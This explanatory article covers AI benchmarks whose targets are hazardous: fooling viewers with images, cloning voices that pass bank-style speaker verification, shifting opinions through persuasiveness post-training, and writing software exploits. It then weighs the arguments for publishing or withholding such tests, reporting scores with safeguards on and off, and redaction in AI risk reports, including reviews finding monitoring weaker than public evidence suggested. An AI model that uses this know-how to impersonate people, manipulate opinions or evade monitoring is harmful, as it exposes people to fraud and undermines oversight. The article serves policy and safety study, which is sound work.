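# AI benchmarks whose target is itself a hazard

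## Benchmarks on which a perfect score would be dangerous

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks set harmless goals, such as reading handwritten digits or answering exam questions. Others set goals that are dangerous for a system to reach, such as producing pictures that people take for photographs, copying a real person's voice, writing messages that change people's minds, or creating working attacks on software. Computer graphics, speech synthesis, persuasion research and cybersecurity all have tests of this kind, and a high score on them is a warning even when the system has earned it fairly. Researchers disagree about what to do with these tests, partly because benchmarks do more than measure performance.

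### The uses of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, which defines what the system must predict; a standard dataset, split into training and evaluation portions; a metric; and a public leaderboard that ranks the systems. Its example is MNIST, in which the system must identify handwritten digits in small grey images. The metric is the share of correct answers, and current methods reach about 99.87%. The best systems score so high that MNIST no longer tells them apart, a condition called saturation, which in this case harms no one.

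The obvious use of a benchmark is measurement. The score on the evaluation portion is an average over its items,

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where f is the system, x_i an item, y_i the right answer and ℓ the size of the error on that item. If the items are numerous, come at random from one population and played no part in building the system, the average is a fair estimate of how the system will do on new items of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare this with an intelligence test, where the examiner also infers something general from a handful of puzzles. Tests of realism or persuasion mostly lack the y_i, because there is no answer key for a convincing portrait. A judge takes its place, which may be a panel of people or a second neural network. For software attacks it can be a program that checks whether the attack worked.

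Benchmarks also give researchers a goal. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer, and the field made many similar promises to DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the work. After years of disappointment and funding cuts, DARPA adopted shared tasks in the late 1980s, with public training data and unseen test data, to see whether anyone was making progress. These tasks were meant to track progress, but researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they borrow from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes competition on leaderboards as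 the main way the field has advanced.

Finally, developers can use a benchmark's scores as a training signal, from which a model learns to score higher. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes the usual procedure. The model produces several candidate answers to a question, and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats.

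A grader written to evaluate models can serve unchanged as a training signal. The software toolkit behind *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on an AI model, uses the same tasks and scoring code for training and evaluation. *LegoEnv* (2026), a collection of practice tasks for AI agents, took the program that had checked whether each task was sound and used it unchanged as a reward. The model's pass rate rose only from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not statistically significant, while its reward on the training tasks kept climbing. A ready-made grader therefore saves the work of building a training signal, but training on it may not teach the model much.

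A benchmark can be used to measure ability, direct research effort and train models, and these uses conflict when the goal is dangerous. Measuring how well AI systems attack software helps the people who have to defend it, but a leaderboard for attacks encourages work on better attacks, and developers can use a grader for attacks to train a model to carry them out. Whoever publishes the test to measure ability has little control over the other two uses.

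### When a target is hazardous

A benchmark has a hazardous target if reaching that target without cheating increases risk. The definition applies when a perfect score, honestly earned, would leave someone more exposed to fraud, deception or intrusion. A perfect score on MNIST would not do this, but one on ExploitGym would, because that benchmark has AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a higher score reflects more ability or risk and not necessarily a better model.

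The definition leaves open whether reaching the goal would be worth it. A system that copies voices can give speech back to people with aphasia, and a working attack can show a software company which flaw to fix first. The benefits can grow faster than the risks. The definition also doesn't depend on what the designers intended. In a personal blog post, *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, Listwan (2024) contrasts tests that drive commercial progress with tests that look for dangerous abilities. That division separates mathematics from self-copying software, but it fails for images and voices, where the ordinary measures of product quality also measure how well the product can deceive people.

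Benchmarks also differ in how dangerous a perfect score would be. A system that could perfectly imitate any living person from a few seconds of audio would add a good deal of risk, while one that could perfectly draw thumbnail pictures of lemons would add very little.

Goodhart's law describes a different problem. As usually stated, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because the score rises while the thing it stood for does not. In speech synthesis, for example, engineers test whether a synthetic voice is intelligible by running speech-recognition software on it and counting the wrong words. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a paper on how researchers should evaluate synthetic speech, that models trained to lower this count tend to drift into a monotone, so the speech gets worse even though the software makes fewer mistakes.

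When a benchmark's target is hazardous, the worry is that the dangerous ability really does rise with the score. The usual remedy for Goodhart's law is a metric that is harder to satisfy without doing the real thing. For a hazardous target, such a metric gives a more accurate warning but is also a more effective goal for anyone who wants the hazard. A gamed score is a false alarm, because the system is less dangerous than the score suggests. Both problems can affect a single benchmark, and part of interpreting a score is deciding which of them is present.

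Ordinary dual use is another separate case, in which the goal is harmless but the skill needed to reach it has other applications. For example, several cybersecurity benchmarks test whether a model can write a patch for a flawed program. A model that understands a flaw well enough to fix it has some of the knowledge an attacker needs, but someone would have to give it a different task to do harm. On ExploitGym, the scored product is the attack itself. Wang and colleagues call exploitation "inherently dual-use", meaning that defenders and attackers both have reasons to want exploits. This is true, but the benchmark is still in the hazardous class because the definition concerns risk, not the balance of uses.

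Some security benchmarks are borderline cases. They reward a model for producing an input that makes a flawed program misbehave, without gaining control of anything. Such an input is more useful to an attacker than a patch but much less useful than an exploit, so it seems fair to treat it as a mildly hazardous target.

### Images: distance from real photographs, and fooled viewers

For nearly a decade researchers have compared image generators mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It measures how far a large set of generated pictures lies from a large set of real ones. To compute it, a researcher runs each picture through Inception-v3, an older network for classifying photographs, and records the 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before its final answer. These numbers describe the picture's content in the network's own terms. The researcher then takes the mean μ and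 the covariance matrix Σ of the numbers across all the real pictures (r) and across all the generated ones (g), typically tens of thousands of them, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the means of the two sets. The second compares how the features spread out and vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and 0 means the two sets have identical means and covariances.

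With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this feature, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The distance is (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.2)² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Most of this distance comes from the generator putting too much of the feature into its pictures on average, and only a little from its pictures varying too widely.

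Image generators have already scored better than real photographs on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. The standard test compares generated pictures with the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 rather than 0 because they differ from those in the training set. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.72, reached by using FID as a training signal. Others had thought this impractical because a reliable FID needs about 50,000 pictures and a training step can handle perhaps a thousand. The method keeps running statistics over many earlier batches and adjusts the generator only through the current one.

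The result also illustrates Goodhart's law. A record FID is weak evidence that a generator can deceive anyone. When the team showed people pairs of pictures, they still preferred the real photographs to pictures from the best generator in the study. The team also trained a smaller generator on the features of SigLIP, a more modern network. Its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, but its distance from real photographs, averaged over six networks, fell by more than half, and its pictures showed better-formed objects. *AdvFD* (2026), a later paper on image generation, calls the general pattern "Fréchet hacking", in which a generator improves quickly on the features it trains on and much more slowly on others.

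*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) tests how well people can tell generated pictures from real ones. Viewers first had to pass a qualifying round by correctly classifying at least 65% of the real pictures and 65% of the generated ones. The researchers then showed each viewer 50 real and 50 generated pictures, told them that the split was even, and gave them unlimited time to judge whether each picture was real. The headline score is the share of all 100 pictures that viewers get wrong. The fooling rate, one component of that score, is the share of generated pictures that they judge to be real.

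When viewers score 50% accuracy, the pictures are indistinguishable in the sense that viewers call generated pictures real as often as they call real ones real. Suppose they call a real picture real with probability a, and a generated picture real with probability b, which is the fooling rate. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is half of a plus half of (1 − b), which equals one half exactly when a equals b. The fooling rate itself need not be 50%. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, viewers of small celebrity portraits by the best generator, StyleGAN, called 62.2% of the fakes and 60.7% of the real photographs real. They were wrong on 50.7% of the pictures overall, about what guessing would produce. On large, sharp portraits by the same kind of generator, their error rate was only 27.6%.

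The two ways of scoring images can rank generators very differently. On the small portraits, StyleGAN had an FID of 131.7 and an older generator, ProGAN, had 2.5, so the automatic measure rated StyleGAN far worse even though it was the more deceptive system.

People now score near chance even when the pictures aren't tiny. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort photographs from pictures made with the commercial generator Midjourney, and they were right 54% of the time. The 120 pictures were deliberately difficult, so the figure shows what a careful person can do with the generator, not how its average output fares. The careful person may be the more relevant case for judging risk. The fooling rate is a hazardous target because a benchmark that uses it ranks generators higher the more often they deceive people.

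### Voices: a score borrowed from the security check

Speech researchers use both listeners and machines to evaluate synthetic speech. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a Microsoft voice-cloning system, describes typical versions of the standard listening tests. In a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), listeners hear a synthetic clip and a real recording and rate the synthetic one from −3, much worse, to 3, much better. In a similarity mean opinion score (SMOS), they rate from 1 to 5 how much a clip sounds like the person in a sample recording. Human parity on these tests means that the synthetic speech scores at least as well as real speech. On SMOS, listeners can even rate the clone as closer to the sample than another genuine recording of the same person.

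Listening tests are slow and costly, so most papers also report an automatic measure of speaker similarity, often under the name SIM. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers, an embedding, which it has learned to make similar for recordings of one person and different for recordings of different people. SIM is the cosine of the angle between the embedding u of the real voice and the embedding v of the synthetic one:

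$$\mathrm{SIM}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine of two embeddings lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Yang, Wang and colleagues note that speech researchers take the speaker encoder from speaker-verification models, the kind of system a bank uses to check that a caller is the account holder. Such a system computes the similarity between the caller's voice and the voice on file, and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, according to *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a paper on defending these systems. SIM is the same sort of quantity. A developer who reports a high SIM has run a synthetic voice through a verification model and found that it scores as very similar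 to the real person's voice. A high score is thus close to a successful impersonation, whatever the developer intended.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two genuine recordings of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity. Clones from three freely available systems averaged between 0.56 and 0.68. The researchers set the threshold to admit only one impostor in ten thousand, but between 43% and 83% of the clones passed. The abstract mentions commercial systems, but the researchers trained the verifier in the experiment themselves, so these rates do not carry over to any particular bank.

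A clone with a high SIM may still fail to get into a bank account. The bank may use a different encoder from the one on which the clone scored well. It can also run a detector that looks for traces of synthesis, although the error rate of the detector that Hong and colleagues tested rose from 0.83% on familiar synthesis systems to 24.84% on unfamiliar ones. SIM is also an imperfect measure of likeness. Background noise and even the choice of words affect it, and Yang, Wang and colleagues add that above a certain level further gains make little audible difference. If that is right, raising SIM beyond that level does little for listeners but may still widen the margin by which a clone clears a verification system's threshold.

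Developers train models on this score as well as reporting it. The reward in *AuK Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open speech model, includes the cosine between the embeddings of the cloned and real voices, computed with ready-made verification models. *FlexiVoice* (2026) describes a system that lets users set the emotion of a cloned voice. Its developers found that rewarding the cosine interfered with emotional speech. To make the speech more expressive, they instead gave a reward whenever a verification model accepted the output as the same speaker, which amounts to a point for every impersonation that passes. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), the similarity reward stops rising once the cosine reaches 0.85.

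Such training works. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to set a record for speaker similarity on a public Chinese test, overtaking a closed commercial system for the first time. The improvement carried over to verification models other than the one in the reward. This is evidence that the result is not just a case of Goodhart's law, and it gives a bank less reason to feel protected by using its own encoder.

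### Persuasion: opinion shift against a control group

A persuasive message has no reference recording to match, so researchers measure what it does to people. They assign participants at random to two groups. One group reads a message from the AI system or talks with it about some issue, and the other, the control group, does not. Everyone then states how far they agree with a position, usually on a numerical scale. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups:

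$$\text{effect}=\bar{y}_{\text{AI}}-\bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI group and the control group both start at an average agreement of 50 out of 100. After the conversations, the AI group is at 58 and the control group is at 51, so the effect is 7 points. Subtracting the control group's score accounts for shifts that happen without the AI, such as when people think about a question a second time or see something in the news. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair because it leaves the groups alike, on average, in everything except contact with the AI.

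A perfect score is harder to picture here than in the other fields. A system that earned one could bring anyone to any position, and few people would want anybody to have such a system. A seven-point shift in opinion counts the same whether it came from accurate facts or invented ones, so the score doesn't show how much of the shift is due to harmful manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for example by deceit. The score is also an average of stated opinions, and people may vote differently from how they answer a survey.

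Even this measure, which requires human participants, can be used to make a model more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes training a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations covering 707 political issues to predict how much each turn of a conversation would change a person's belief. This second model could then choose among several possible replies. The paper calls methods of this kind persuasiveness post-training and reports that they substantially increased the persuasive effect on real people. Once the prediction model exists, comparing the persuasiveness of replies no longer requires new participants. Its predictions can be wrong, however, and a system that relies on them may come to exploit their errors, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

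### Exploits: the share of flaws turned into working attacks

An exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Most flaws have not yet been turned into exploits. A strange file may crash a program, for example, but an expert can take a long time to turn that crash into control of the machine. Benchmarks for writing exploits give an AI agent a set of flawed programs and count the flaws it turns into exploits.

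ExploitGym contains 898 flaws from real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the agent must submit a secret value that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI system then reviews the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one. These checks guard against Goodhart's law. Such defences can work well when success is a matter of fact, and here it is hard to submit the secret value without carrying out the attack.

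In the designers' 2026 experiments, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws (about 17%) within a two-hour limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120 (about 13%). Standard protections in the target software were off, and turning them on lowered the success rates substantially, but not to zero. The companies had also switched off the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a model to do, so the scores reflect what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The agents also did not have to find the flaws themselves. A perfect score would mean that a model could turn any flaw of these kinds into an attack within two hours, given a description and a triggering input.

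Scores in this field are more closely tied to harm than in the other three, because a model earns each point by carrying out a successful attack, though only inside a sealed test environment. FID scores are the least closely tied to harm, since an image generator can reach a record score with pictures that people still rank below photographs.

### What there is to publish

Talk of publishing a benchmark usually runs together several things that its makers could release or keep back one at a time.

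| | Images | Voices | Persuasion | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Kinds of picture to produce | Sentences to speak, with voice samples | Issues, and positions to argue for | Flawed programs and inputs that trigger the flaws |
| Answers and graders | Inception-v3 with statistics of real photographs; a panel of viewers | Speaker-verification model; a panel of listeners | Survey with a control group; a model that predicts belief change | Check for the secret value; known exploits for the same flaws |
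| Scores | FID, fooling rate | SIM, CMOS, SMOS | Points of opinion shift | Number or share of flaws exploited |
| Methods for scoring well | Training on FID itself | Reinforcement learning on speaker similarity | Persuasiveness post-training | Agent software, prompts and training recipes |

Publishing a benchmark's tasks and graders lets other people repeat the measurement, but the graders also give developers what they need for a training signal. Nobody can learn how to do anything from scores alone, but defenders can learn what to expect and competitors can learn what is possible. Publishing methods for scoring well passes on the ability most directly. Yang, Geng and colleagues released their code and trained generators along with their scores, which is normal and welcome practice in machine learning, but doing the same with exploits would distribute attack tools. Releasing a model is a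 separate decision, because a laboratory can publish every detail of a test without releasing the model it tested.

Withholding a grader matters more the harder it would be for someone else to build another. Speaker-verification models are already public, so a laboratory that withheld its own would change little. A panel of viewers is cheap, since Zhou and colleagues could get a stable fooling score from 30 people for about $60. An attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked without a grader. Withholding a model that predicts changes of political belief would matter more, because training one took tens of thousands of conversations with real people.

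In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that statistical theory always advised keeping test data in a vault so that nobody could tune a system to it, but machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet anyway. The advice was meant to keep scores accurate. When the target is hazardous, there is a second reason to consider keeping the data secret, but outsiders also have a stronger reason to want to see it.

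There are four main positions on what to do. The first is to publish the tests and their scores, on the grounds that defenders, regulators and the public cannot prepare for an ability they cannot measure. The second is to withhold them or give access only to vetted people or organisations, because a good test of a dangerous ability also helps people to build it. The third is to keep measuring but set a score ceiling, which developers agree not to exceed, or to exceed only after meeting set conditions. The fourth is to measure something else and reward systems for a property that is safe to maximise, such as how reliably people can detect and trace a synthetic voice.

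## The case for publishing the tests and the scores

The case for publication starts from the idea that people who don't know what AI systems can do will prepare badly for them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this case at some length in 2023. His Alignment Research Center was then incubating the team now called METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. He had been urging the team to share more of its work, and it asked him to explain his reasons publicly.

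### Christiano's argument

Christiano wanted evaluators to publish their tasks and evaluation methods, the results of particular systems, and descriptions of those systems' strengths and weaknesses. He was mainly interested in agents, programs in which a language model breaks a task into steps and carries them out. He even favored publishing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this might draw more money into AI but argued that it would still reduce the risk on balance.

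Much of Christiano's case concerns people who underestimate AI. A company that underestimates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a cautious company can err if it wrongly assumes that its model cannot distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities, and without a frightening accident, most of that evidence has to come from measurement. Better public knowledge also makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". He expected them to matter most over the following few years, while AI could still surprise people.

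Published results help developers too, but Christiano expected them to help developers less. People who work with language models every day already have a good feel for them, so written results mostly inform everybody else. The developers pushing hardest were already short of computing power and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. People also tend to find useful tricks without published results. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, several people had independently found that it could reason better by writing out its steps. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

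Another part of the argument is that faster progress on agents in particular would do little harm and might do some good. People can read the steps an agent takes, which makes it easier to supervise than a model trained only to get results. Better agents also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. Companies in 2023 were spending billions on larger models. If they were spending far less on agents, easy improvements were accumulating, and someone could make them all at once later, when AI would be more dangerous. Making them early would slow later progress.

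The trade can be written down. Suppose that speeding up agents by one day now slows progress by g days later, and that a day later is worth v times as much as a day now. The trade breaks even when

$$g\,v=1$$

Christiano guessed that g was about 0.5, with anything from 0 to 0.9 seeming reasonable, and that v was about 2 for technical safety research. Their product is then 1, which is break-even. For policy work he expected the value of a day to double several times. After two doublings v is 4 and the product is 2, a clear gain. If g is only 0.1, the trade is a loss in both cases. He leaned towards thinking that faster progress on agents was good, but said he would hesitate to speed it up on purpose.

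Either part of Christiano's argument is enough for his conclusion. Someone could favour sharing because they think the benefit of public understanding far outweighs the harm of some acceleration, or because they think faster progress on agents is harmless. Christiano had put agents first, but in the discussion that followed he called the material on understanding probably more important. One commenter accepted all the key points about understanding, was much less sure about agents, and still favoured substantial sharing, with great care over anything that might leak technical secrets. Another thought sharing was good overall but rejected the argument about agents, because they expected the fastest route to be training agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit.

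That objection looks stronger now than it did in 2023. Developers now train agents with reinforcement learning on large collections of practice tasks, and agents are no longer a neglected area. The case for publishing the tests and scores therefore has to rest on the understanding they provide.

Christiano also argued that limiting what the public knows could itself end in catastrophe. He therefore denied that silence is the cautious choice and said evaluators should decide by their best estimate of the harms and benefits. His own team was more reserved, leaving the transcripts and the details of the agents out of its 2023 account of tests on GPT-4 and Claude.

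### Checks, rules and defences

A company that tests its own model has a motive to present the results favorably. That is harder when outsiders can rerun the test or at least inspect the data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and relied partly on its own tests instead. The miscount may have been an innocent mistake, but mistakes like it are hard to find without the individual answers.

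The evaluators need checking as well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and companies can pick the friendly evaluators. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own view. Some material may still remain unpublished. When METR reported on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

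Regulation also depends on public evidence, because a law that demands extra precautions above some level of ability is useful only if companies measure that ability in the same way. Cotra adds that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally awkward. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from moving fast, so she expects them to weigh safety against speed differently.

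Defenders have a more practical need to know what threats they face. If a bank learns how often cloned voices got past the verification model that Hong and colleagues tested, it has good reason not to rely on voice alone. It can learn this without access to the clones. ExploitGym also points out that defenders have uses for exploits.

### Scores with and without safeguards

A single score can mislead even when it is public and correct. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that companies report one score for a version of the model that refuses nothing and another for the version with its safeguards in place.

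The score without safeguards estimates the worst case. Attackers can get round safeguards with a clever prompt, retrain the model through the company's own customisation service, or steal its parameters. The score with safeguards shows how much a user can get from the model as the company offers it, though only as a minimum, since nobody can try every trick. The two together suggest what to do with a model:

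| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe behind restricted access, if the company protects the parameters | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

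Companies rarely reported both. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the fullest that Bowen and colleagues found. Google described only tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on, although customers could retrain the model on any data they liked. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. Meta ran cybersecurity tests on models it described as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. A refused task scores zero, so a score like Meta's can understate what a system is able to do.

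The team tested its approach on four models. Outsiders could not get versions without safeguards, so the team estimated the models' ability from about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. An automatic grader judged how far each model complied.

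OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did about equally well on the chemistry, answering 70% to 75% of questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on the chemistry and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied about as rarely as o1. If a regulator tolerates at most 60% correct, o1 might be acceptable with restricted access, while GPT-4o needs better safeguards first. The other two might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four might be fit for release, though GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a reason for concern about its successors.

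Bowen and colleagues stress that these figures are an illustration, not a safety assessment. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is about two requests, and passing a multiple-choice exam is very different from making a weapon. But the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o still supports the point, because a reader who saw only the chemistry scores would have treated the two models alike. The same information is missing for exploits, because the ExploitGym scores come from models with their safeguards off. The proposal would have the companies add a second score with the safeguards on.

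The proposal would make less public than its title may suggest. The public would learn, at a minimum, whether a model had crossed a set threshold. Government bodies would receive the full methods and results and access to the model without safeguards, and would write summaries for everyone else. The second draft of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act contained a similar idea, a comparison of each model's risk with and without safeguards.

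### What redaction can hide

Companies already publish long reports on the dangers of their models, with parts blacked out. Anthropic gives two grounds for redacting text in its report on Claude Mythos Preview: it might increase the risk of misuse, or it might reveal more about commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. Both are reasonable, but readers can't easily tell which one applied to a blacked-out passage, or whether reading it would have changed their view of the model's dangers.

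Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and gave METR the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public learned that the examples mattered without seeing them.

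If limited ability is the main reason to think a model safe, outsiders have a particular interest in how its abilities are measured. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers move faster.

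Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research with the private version, which gave a central estimate of a speedup just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. The two versions don't contradict each other, but a regulator with only the public one would have worried less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

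METR's partial remedy is to tell readers whether the missing material mattered. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This helps only if readers trust the evaluator, the issue Cotra's argument began with.

None of the hidden material was a score on a test of voice cloning or hacking, so these cases bear on such tests only indirectly. They are good evidence that a redacted report can give readers too favourable an impression, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, because examples of what a monitoring system misses could also help someone evade it.

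### Which releases the arguments support

The need for public understanding is mostly a reason to publish scores and a description of the test's design. Readers need to know what kind of tasks the test contains, how long the system had, whether the system's safeguards were on and how the grader worked. A minister does not need access to a test's 898 flawed programs to understand that a model turned 157 of them into attacks.

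Christiano asked for the tasks to be published as well, but his estimate that the benefits are five to ten times the downsides does not settle the matter for hazardous targets. The downside he weighed was faster AI progress, and his main concern was AI systems taking control from people. He did not count the harm a criminal might do with published attack tasks, an omission that matters little for publishing scores but a good deal for publishing tasks and graders.

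Regulators also need scores and a shared design. They have some need for the tasks themselves, to check that a company has not picked easy ones, but they could keep these confidential. Defenders can do a lot with scores if the results show which protections worked, though they sometimes need the test material too. A bank may want cloned voices to try out its own detector, and to fix a flaw, a software company needs the input that triggers it, but neither has to get the material from a public website.

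Only the argument about rerunning results clearly supports releasing the tasks and graders, and even that does not require releasing the answers. ExploitGym's checker looks for a secret value, so an outsider could repeat the test without seeing a known exploit. To confirm the figure of 157, however, the outsider would also need the model without its safeguards, which companies do not release.

The risk of a full release depends on the field. Another of Christiano's commenters suggested asking what people would have done anyway, and thought it clearly good to test in a controlled setting what others were about to try in the open. By that standard, publishing a test of image realism or speaker similarity adds very little risk, since anyone can already get the graders. Releasing a model that predicts changes in political belief would add more, and outsiders don't need it to check a persuasion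 result, because they can run an ordinary survey with a control group.

The case for publishing is weakest for methods of scoring well. Christiano would release small improvements when they are hard to separate from the results, and Cotra wants companies to share enough detail for competitors to copy their safety practices. Neither argument supports publishing a method for training a model to write better exploits.

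## The case for withholding or restricting them

Many people who want to restrict dangerous tests agree that the public should know what AI systems can do. They mainly object to releasing the tasks, the graders and the methods for scoring well. They argue that a published test shows which harmful skill is worth having, provides a ready way to train a model in that skill, and encourages developers to compete for first place. They also argue that people who would misuse the skill need only a little help, while defenders need a lot of time.

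### What a published test gives away

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosophy paper, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. Four of the types it lists apply to benchmarks.

A data hazard is a risk posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a benchmark, the tasks and graders pose this risk. Examples include the inputs that trigger the software flaws in ExploitGym and any scoring program that a developer can use in training.

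An idea hazard is an idea that creates risk even when shared without details. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb showed other countries that an attempt to build one could succeed. A benchmark score can have the same effect. If a criminal group reads that a model turned 157 flaws into attacks, it learns that this is possible, though not how to do it.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the ones that work. Bostrom observes that the better defenders are at focusing on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. A benchmark shortens the adversary's search because it lists tasks that experts thought worth testing.

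A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Bostrom's example is a good scholar who avoids an important subject because it attracts cranks. Leaderboards probably have the opposite effect, because first place on a hard hacking test shows investors and recruits that a laboratory is good at its work. This gives the laboratory a reason to build an ability it may have no other use for.

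Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. His types help people locate the risk in a release, but they are not enough to decide whether to go ahead with it.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, trace how a new ability leads to harm, with voice cloning as their example. Criminals first have to know the ability exists and believe it is worth using. A scammer who is convinced that cloned voices are useful may still have to persuade a boss to pay for them, and an authoritative third party makes that easier. Criminals then need the skill to use the ability. To keep using it, they must also be able to tell that it is profitable, and some will give up if they can't. A public ranking of voice cloners by speaker similarity helps most in convincing criminals that the ability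 is worth using, because it is independent evidence that the product works.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet", since people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it. Researchers could generate fairly realistic faces for more than a year before websites let anyone do so with a click. Makers of fake accounts, who had been using photographs of real people that a reverse image search could expose, could then use generated faces instead. Ovadya and Whittlestone also note that many ordinary research goals "may be directly weaponizable if achieved", which is close to the definition of a hazardous target. This makes restriction difficult, because nobody can separate the dangerous research from the rest of the field.

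### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

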